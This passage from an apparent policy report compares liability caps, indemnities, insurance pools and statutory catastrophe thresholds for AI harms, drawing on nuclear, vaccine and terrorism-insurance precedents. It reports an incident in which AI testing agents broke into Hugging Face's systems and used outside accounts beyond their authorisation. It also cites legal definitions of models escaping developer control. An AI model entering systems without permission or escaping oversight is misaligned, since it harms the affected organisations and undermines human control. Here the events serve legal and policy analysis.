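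The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still licenses vaccines and inspects factories. Federal licensing began in 1902, so the compensation program did not cause this oversight. But the 1986 law that created the program strengthened oversight by requiring doctors to report certain injuries and letting the FDA order recalls of dangerous products. The government opened a national reporting system in 1990, and in 1999 reports to it helped reveal that a new rotavirus vaccine could cause a serious bowel obstruction. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine about a year after the FDA approved it.

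Regulators may still struggle to do everything liability would have done. In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 bars claims that a manufacturer should have used a safer vaccine design. Two justices dissented, arguing that no federal agency made companies keep improving their designs. If the law also protected AI developers from lawsuits over a model's design, they might similarly meet an inspector's minimum standard but stop looking for safer methods.

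### Did the indemnity bring the inspectors?

Most of these schemes combine financial protection with inspections, but the timing suggests that dangerous industries often attract both.

| Scheme | Who pays for the largest covered losses? | Who inspects? | What happened to oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear power | Originally the government; now the industry up to a limit | NRC | Became stricter after an accident, as the federal indemnity was ending |
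| Energy Department contractors | Government | Energy Department | Congress added fines when it renewed the indemnity, but enforcement took eight years to begin |
| Commercial space launch | Insurers first, then possibly the government | FAA | Licensing began before the indemnity |
| Terrorism insurance | Insurers and the government, with later charges on policyholders | No program inspectors | The program added data collection but no building inspections |
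| Childhood vaccines | Buyers, through a tax on vaccines | FDA | Licensing was much older, but Congress added reporting and recall powers |

An indemnity is neither necessary nor sufficient for close oversight. Under the terrorism program, the government took on a large potential loss without adding inspectors. Nuclear power and vaccines are still inspected closely, even though the government has promised to pay little or nothing from general taxation.

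The best evidence that indemnity can cause oversight comes from the Energy Department's contractors, because Congress put the fines into the same law that renewed their indemnity. The Chernobyl disaster two years earlier and existing criticism of the poor condition of American weapons plants may also have contributed, so Congress might have introduced fines without renewing the indemnity. Still, the contractors had more reason to accept the fines if refusing them could have cost them their indemnity.

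This suggests that governments are more likely to use an indemnity to negotiate conditions than to calculate how much each inspection would save them. A company that needs protection may accept conditions it would otherwise fight. Unlike the terrorism program, the 1988 nuclear law attached safety requirements to its protection, although its supporters had to wait years for enforcement.

### Pairing caps with inspections of AI developers

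Kierans and colleagues recommend a similar exchange for AI. Developers would document their tests, safety decisions and reasons for accepting particular risks, and a federal body would certify their practices. A liability cap would encourage developers to take part. The documentation would begin during development, because a company may use its most advanced model internally for a long time before selling it.

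The proposal cites Price-Anderson, which is weak evidence that a cap can encourage companies to adopt high safety standards voluntarily. The cap encouraged companies to build reactors, but they submitted to inspection because they needed an NRC license. A federal AI inspector would have much less power if certification were purely voluntary.

Kierans and colleagues would also keep developers responsible for misuse if they had failed to secure their systems, as nuclear operators are for sabotage. This would preserve developers' incentive to secure their systems, which Ball's safe harbor would remove.

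In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout recommends that an indemnity program expire after a set time or gradually move more responsibility to companies. An expiration date would give Congress regular chances to change the inspection rules as models changed. But if developers and their customers came to depend on the indemnity, lawmakers might renew it on weak terms to avoid disrupting the industry.

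The government would also need to choose the inspector carefully. Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. A separate safety agency would avoid that conflict of interest, although moving nuclear regulators into the NRC didn't immediately change how they worked. Delay would be more damaging in AI than in nuclear power. If enforcement took eight years to begin, as it did at the Energy Department, developers would release many generations of models in the meantime.

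#### What if the government hires the developer?

Researchers have published little about how to supervise an AI developer that the government hires and indemnifies. Public Law 85-804 lets the president and some agencies indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work that helps national defense. According to the Department of Energy, officials must approve the indemnity for particular projects, and the indemnity excludes liability caused by gross negligence or willful misconduct. The law could plausibly apply to a military AI project, but it does not establish safety inspections or fines.

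A government-backed project could give officials excellent access to a model while making them reluctant to stop it. Suppose the Defense Department agreed to pay for all the harm caused by an experimental cyber agent. It would then have a strong reason to inspect the developer thoroughly, but if officials thought a rival country would soon have a similar agent, they might accept a weak test environment to avoid a six-month delay. The department would face the same conflict between safety and production that the Energy Department had at its weapons plants.

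The kind of agreement a developer has with the government could affect whether it is protected at all. For nuclear accidents, the Energy Department generally covers work that directly benefits it. It usually doesn't cover grant recipients doing their own work, and it decides on joint projects case by case. If Congress copied these rules for AI, two developers training similar models with public money could face very different liabilities. A developer with a grant might also receive less supervision, because the department monitors most grant recipients very little.

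Under existing nuclear law, the government may have to pay for accidents caused by companies it cannot fine for breaking nuclear safety rules. The Energy Department's indemnity covers anyone legally liable for an accident in the United States arising from its contractors' work, even a company with no contract. When Congress debated the original Act in 1957, one example was an airline whose badly maintained plane crashed into a reactor. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent from a developer with no contract broke into a weapons plant and caused a radiation release, the government might have to pay the damages the developer owed. But the government's power to fine companies for breaking nuclear safety rules covers only contractors, subcontractors and suppliers with an indemnity agreement, so it could not use that power to make the developer secure the agent beforehand.

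## Which events would count, and who would pay for the same loss under each regime

All of these schemes treat some accidents differently from the rest, so the law has to define which accidents qualify. Members of an industry pool need to know when they owe money, taxpayers need to know when a backstop starts to pay, and victims need to know when an immunity bars their claims. Ordinary liability law doesn't need this definition because it applies the same rules to a loss of any size.

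### What unclear wording cost Merck

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. It had "all risks" property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government. The American and British governments had blamed NotPetya on the Russian military.

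Merck sued in 2018. A New Jersey court ruled in its favor in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion required military action and did not cover this cyberattack. The insurers still fighting the case settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear it.

Merck had annual revenue of about $40 billion and could afford to wait more than five years. A hospital that lost $50 million to a rogue AI agent might close during a wait that long. In response to the wider problem, Lloyd's of London required its insurers to explicitly exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies, starting in 2023.

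Even with clearer wording, someone has to establish who was behind an attack. Suppose thieves used a stolen AI model to shut down a power grid. Under an exclusion like the one at Lloyd's, the insurer would pay if the thieves were ordinary criminals, but might pay nothing if a foreign intelligence service directed them. Investigators could need months to find out, and the evidence might be classified.

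### Thresholds in laws and drafts

Most American proposals define a catastrophe by its size and its cause. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, also takes this approach.

| Law or draft | Size of the harm | Cause of the harm | What the definition controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Any harm from a covered model | Strict liability |
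| Illinois SB 3444, which died in committee | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting alone in a way that would be a crime | Immunity |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | A judge's power to halt a model |
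| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | Help with a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting alone, or a model evading control | Safety plans and reports |

The last two rows are similar because, as Baker Botts notes, Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's recent AI laws. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used the higher figure of 100 people.

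If an agent escaped its developer's control and killed 70 people, the death toll would be high enough for California's definition but not for the Illinois bill or the Future of Life Institute's bill. The listed causes can matter more than the death toll. A medical model that recommended fatal doses to 200 patients would probably count only under the institute's bill, because nobody used a weapon and the model neither committed a crime nor escaped.

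The word "property" could exclude some of the most expensive failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and much of the cost was lost business. If an AI failure stopped card payments for a week, shops could lose billions of dollars in sales without any damage to their property. Lawmakers would have to include lost income for such a failure to count.

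They would also have to decide whether to add separate losses together. Suppose a defective model corrupted the accounts of 2,000 companies over four months and cost each of them $1 million. The Future of Life Institute's bill counts all the harm in any 12 months, so the $2 billion total could qualify if the losses were property damage. California's law refers to a single incident, and lawyers could argue whether one defect caused one incident or 2,000.

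### Letting an official decide

It may take months to learn whether an accident did $900 million or $1.1 billion of damage. Two federal schemes avoid a long trial over such questions by letting officials decide whether an event qualifies, and the law bars courts from reviewing their decisions.

In the terrorism insurance program, the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Treasury certified no attack in the program's first two decades, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. In nuclear power, if the NRC finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator must waive most of its legal defenses. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not one, so people who sued still had to show that the operator was at fault.

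An official in charge of an AI backstop might be even more reluctant to certify a disaster, because doing so could cost the official's own department billions of dollars. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the decision to an agency that doesn't pay the claims and setting a deadline for the decision.

A scheme could instead pay automatically when some measurement passes a set level, such as the number of hours a payment network is down. Many catastrophe bonds work this way. They pay quickly, but the measurement may not match the damage. Jamaica's $150 million bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024 because the air pressure did not fall low enough to meet its terms.

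### Proving who caused the harm

Even when an event meets every threshold, victims may be unable to show that a particular developer caused their losses. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims must still prove causation. In 1996, a federal judge ruled against people who said the Three Mile Island accident had caused their cancers, because they had not shown that they received enough radiation to cause the disease.

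Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI makes this kind of proof harder because models are opaque and several companies may have shaped the system that caused the harm. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

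How much victims recover depends on how the law divides liability among those at fault. Suppose an AI agent working for a freight company does $10 billion of damage. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the freight company and 20% to an employee who gave the agent careless instructions. The developer can pay $10.3 billion, the freight company has $1 billion and the employee has almost nothing.

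If each defendant owes only its own share, victims collect $5 billion from the developer and $1 billion from the freight company. Many states instead allow joint and several liability in some cases, which lets victims collect the whole amount from any defendant at fault. The developer would then pay all $10 billion and try to recover part of it from the other two. Exclusive liability would produce the same payment without a dispute over percentages.

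Misuse raises a different problem, because a criminal might have succeeded without the model. Suppose a terrorist group had a 10% chance of starting an epidemic on its own and a 30% chance with a model's help. If it succeeds, the probability that the model made the difference is:

(30% − 10%) / 30% = 67%

Civil courts generally require proof that something was more likely than not, so the developer could owe damages for the entire epidemic. If the model had raised the group's chance only to 15%, the same calculation would give 33%, and victims might recover nothing from the developer even though its model had made the epidemic 1.5 times as likely. A statute can avoid this sharp cutoff with looser wording. Illinois's SB 3444 covered harm that a model "materially enabled", which might include both cases, although the bill would have used those words to protect developers.

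### Losses that cross borders

An AI agent that attacked a payment network could harm people in 30 countries within an hour. Courts often apply the law of the place where the damage happened, so victims of the same attack could face 30 different standards of proof and compensation. Tran notes that countries also vary greatly in how well their courts and insurance markets work, which could leave some victims with a valid claim and no practical way to pursue it.

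Even small cases raise these problems. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but if he had, a court would have had to decide where he could bring the case and which country's law applied. In a hypothetical case, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on Meta's Llama models, and it gives patients dangerous advice. The patients could sue the local company fairly easily, but Meta's responsibility would be unclear.

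Nuclear treaties generally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened, which is easy to identify for a reactor. An AI agent might run in an American data center, follow instructions from Singapore and do most of its damage in Germany, so a similar treaty for AI would need another way to choose the court.

A national backstop might also exclude foreign victims. Suppose $15 billion of a $40 billion loss fell outside the United States. Suppose also that private insurance and an industry pool paid $20.5 billion to all victims in proportion to their losses, and the federal backstop covered only Americans. Foreign victims would receive about $7.7 billion and bear the other $7.3 billion themselves. Tran questions whether governments should use public money to underwrite private AI risks if the technology doesn't clearly provide public goods, and lawmakers would probably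 find payments to foreigners even harder to defend.

### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, but it shows how these definitions would apply to a real event. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. OpenAI (2026) later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

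#### What redress did anyone seek?

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for records of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power, but did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not want a legal fight, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report of his CNN interview. With about 200 employees, his company lacked the resources for a long case against a leading AI developer.

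Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, went to court instead, suing OpenAI in September. It seeks no damages, only an order barring the company and its agents from entering computers without permission (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

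California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that its poorly secured testing is a public nuisance and breaks the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

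The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, and 80 violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. Jacobs says in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Hugging Face reviewed more than 17,000 actions by the agents. If a court counted each action as a violation, the maximum penalty would be more than $42.5 million.

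#### Did it meet a threshold?

The intrusion fits several of the listed causes because it was a cyberattack by models operating outside their developer's control, but it was far too small to meet the numerical thresholds. Nobody died, and even a loss equal to the $100 million of computing power Hugging Face requested would be a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. Illinois's bill would not have given OpenAI immunity, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would have made the company strictly liable only if the attack had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

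Anthropic's draft, by contrast, concerns future harm. A judge could halt a model only after finding an imminent risk of harm above the draft's thresholds. The intrusion would be evidence of that risk, but a judge might still want proof that the next attack would be much worse. A coalition of state attorneys general used similar language about OpenAI, saying that its failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states", according to a statement from the Iowa Attorney General.

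#### Would a near-miss rule have applied?

Trout's definition of a Critical AI Occurrence includes near misses, which are events that easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Hugging Face distributes models that many other companies use, so an attacker who altered them could have harmed thousands of businesses. But Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, and OpenAI said its agents were focused on a narrow testing goal. A court could reasonably decide either way. If it found that the incident was a near miss, OpenAI would be strictly liable for the actual damage, which was modest.

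Punitive damages under Weil's proposal could be much larger. Suppose experts thought the test had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident like this one. The expected harm from the catastrophe would be $10 million, and dividing it by 10% would give $100 million in punitive damages. If the experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 instead, OpenAI would owe $1 billion.

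Neither rule would have cost OpenAI anything unless someone with a claim for damages used it. Hugging Face had the best claim and chose not to sue. A near-miss rule would be more reliable if a public official could also enforce it, as Bonta is trying to do under existing law.

Some plaintiffs want courts to act before even a near miss. On 12 November, nonprofits asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that the companies cannot realistically stop the catastrophes their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

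### One $40 billion loss under five regimes

Suppose an AI agent acts without instructions and causes $40 billion of damage, all in the United States. Its developer has $10 billion of assets that courts can reach and $300 million of insurance, the amount CSIS says OpenAI reportedly has. The table applies if the event meets each scheme's definition and victims can prove whatever the law requires.

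| Regime | Developer and its insurer | Other developers | Government | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | $10.3 billion | $0 | $0 | $29.7 billion |
| Uncapped strict liability with $20 billion of required insurance | $30 billion | $0 | $0 | $10 billion |
| $500 million retention, $20 billion pool shared equally by five developers, and a backstop | $4.5 billion | $16 billion | $19.5 billion | $0 |
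| Government insurer | Fees paid beforehand | $0 | $40 billion | $0 |
| Conditional immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 | $40 billion |

The $10.3 billion under ordinary tort law is a maximum. If victims could not prove negligence or a defect, they would get nothing. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the claimant has no contract with the defendant, so shops that only lost sales might recover little.

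Under uncapped liability, how much victims recover depends on how much insurance the law requires. With only the existing $300 million, they would again receive at most $10.3 billion, although they would no longer have to prove negligence. With $30 billion of insurance, they could recover their full losses, but Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide only about $20 billion for one company.

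The pool and backstop pay victims in full only if Congress has committed the $19.5 billion in advance. Under a promise like Price-Anderson's, which only obliges Congress to consider further help, victims might have to bear that amount themselves. The developer would need another $200 million, from its own funds or more insurance, to cover the $500 million retention.

#### Who would have a reason to inspect?

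Suppose the accident has a 1% chance in any year, and an inspection would lead to repairs that cut that chance to 0.5%. The repairs would prevent $200 million of expected harm a year. The next table shows how that saving would be divided among those who would otherwise pay. It assumes the developer's premiums and fees fall with the risk, so some of an insurer's saving would eventually go to the developer.

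| Regime | Outsiders with a reason to inspect, and their expected yearly saving | Developer's own expected saving | Outsiders' incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | Insurer, $1.5 million | $51.5 million | Weak |
| Uncapped strict liability with $20 billion of required insurance | Insurers, $100 million | $150 million | Strong |
| Retention, pool and backstop | First insurers, $2.5 million; other developers, $80 million; government, $97.5 million | $22.5 million | Moderate, because several parties share it |
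| Government insurer | Government, $200 million | $200 million | Strong on paper |
| Conditional immunity | Verifier, no saving on damages | $0 | Depends on the verifier's license and fees |

Under ordinary tort law, the developer has some reason to be careful, but its insurer has too little at stake to pay for a thorough inspection. Requiring $20 billion of insurance makes such an inspection worth paying for, provided that one insurer or a pool leads it instead of each insurer waiting for another to do so.

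The developer would gain less from the repairs under the layered scheme than under ordinary tort law, because other companies and taxpayers would pay most of the loss. Oversight of the developer therefore depends on the government and the other four developers. The repairs would save each of those four $20 million a year, which could pay for an inspection, but the developer might refuse to let competitors examine an unreleased model.

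A government insurer has the most to save, but the officials who order inspections do not keep the money. Trout's version would also set its fees mainly from a survey of experts. If the experts estimated the risk at 1%, the fee would be $400 million, and it would fall to $200 million only if they learned about the repairs and believed the repairs had worked.

Under conditional immunity, victims stand to gain the whole $200 million but have no right to inspect the developer. Ohio's bill would at least assign inspection to a licensed verifier, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have let a developer qualify for immunity without any outside inspection.
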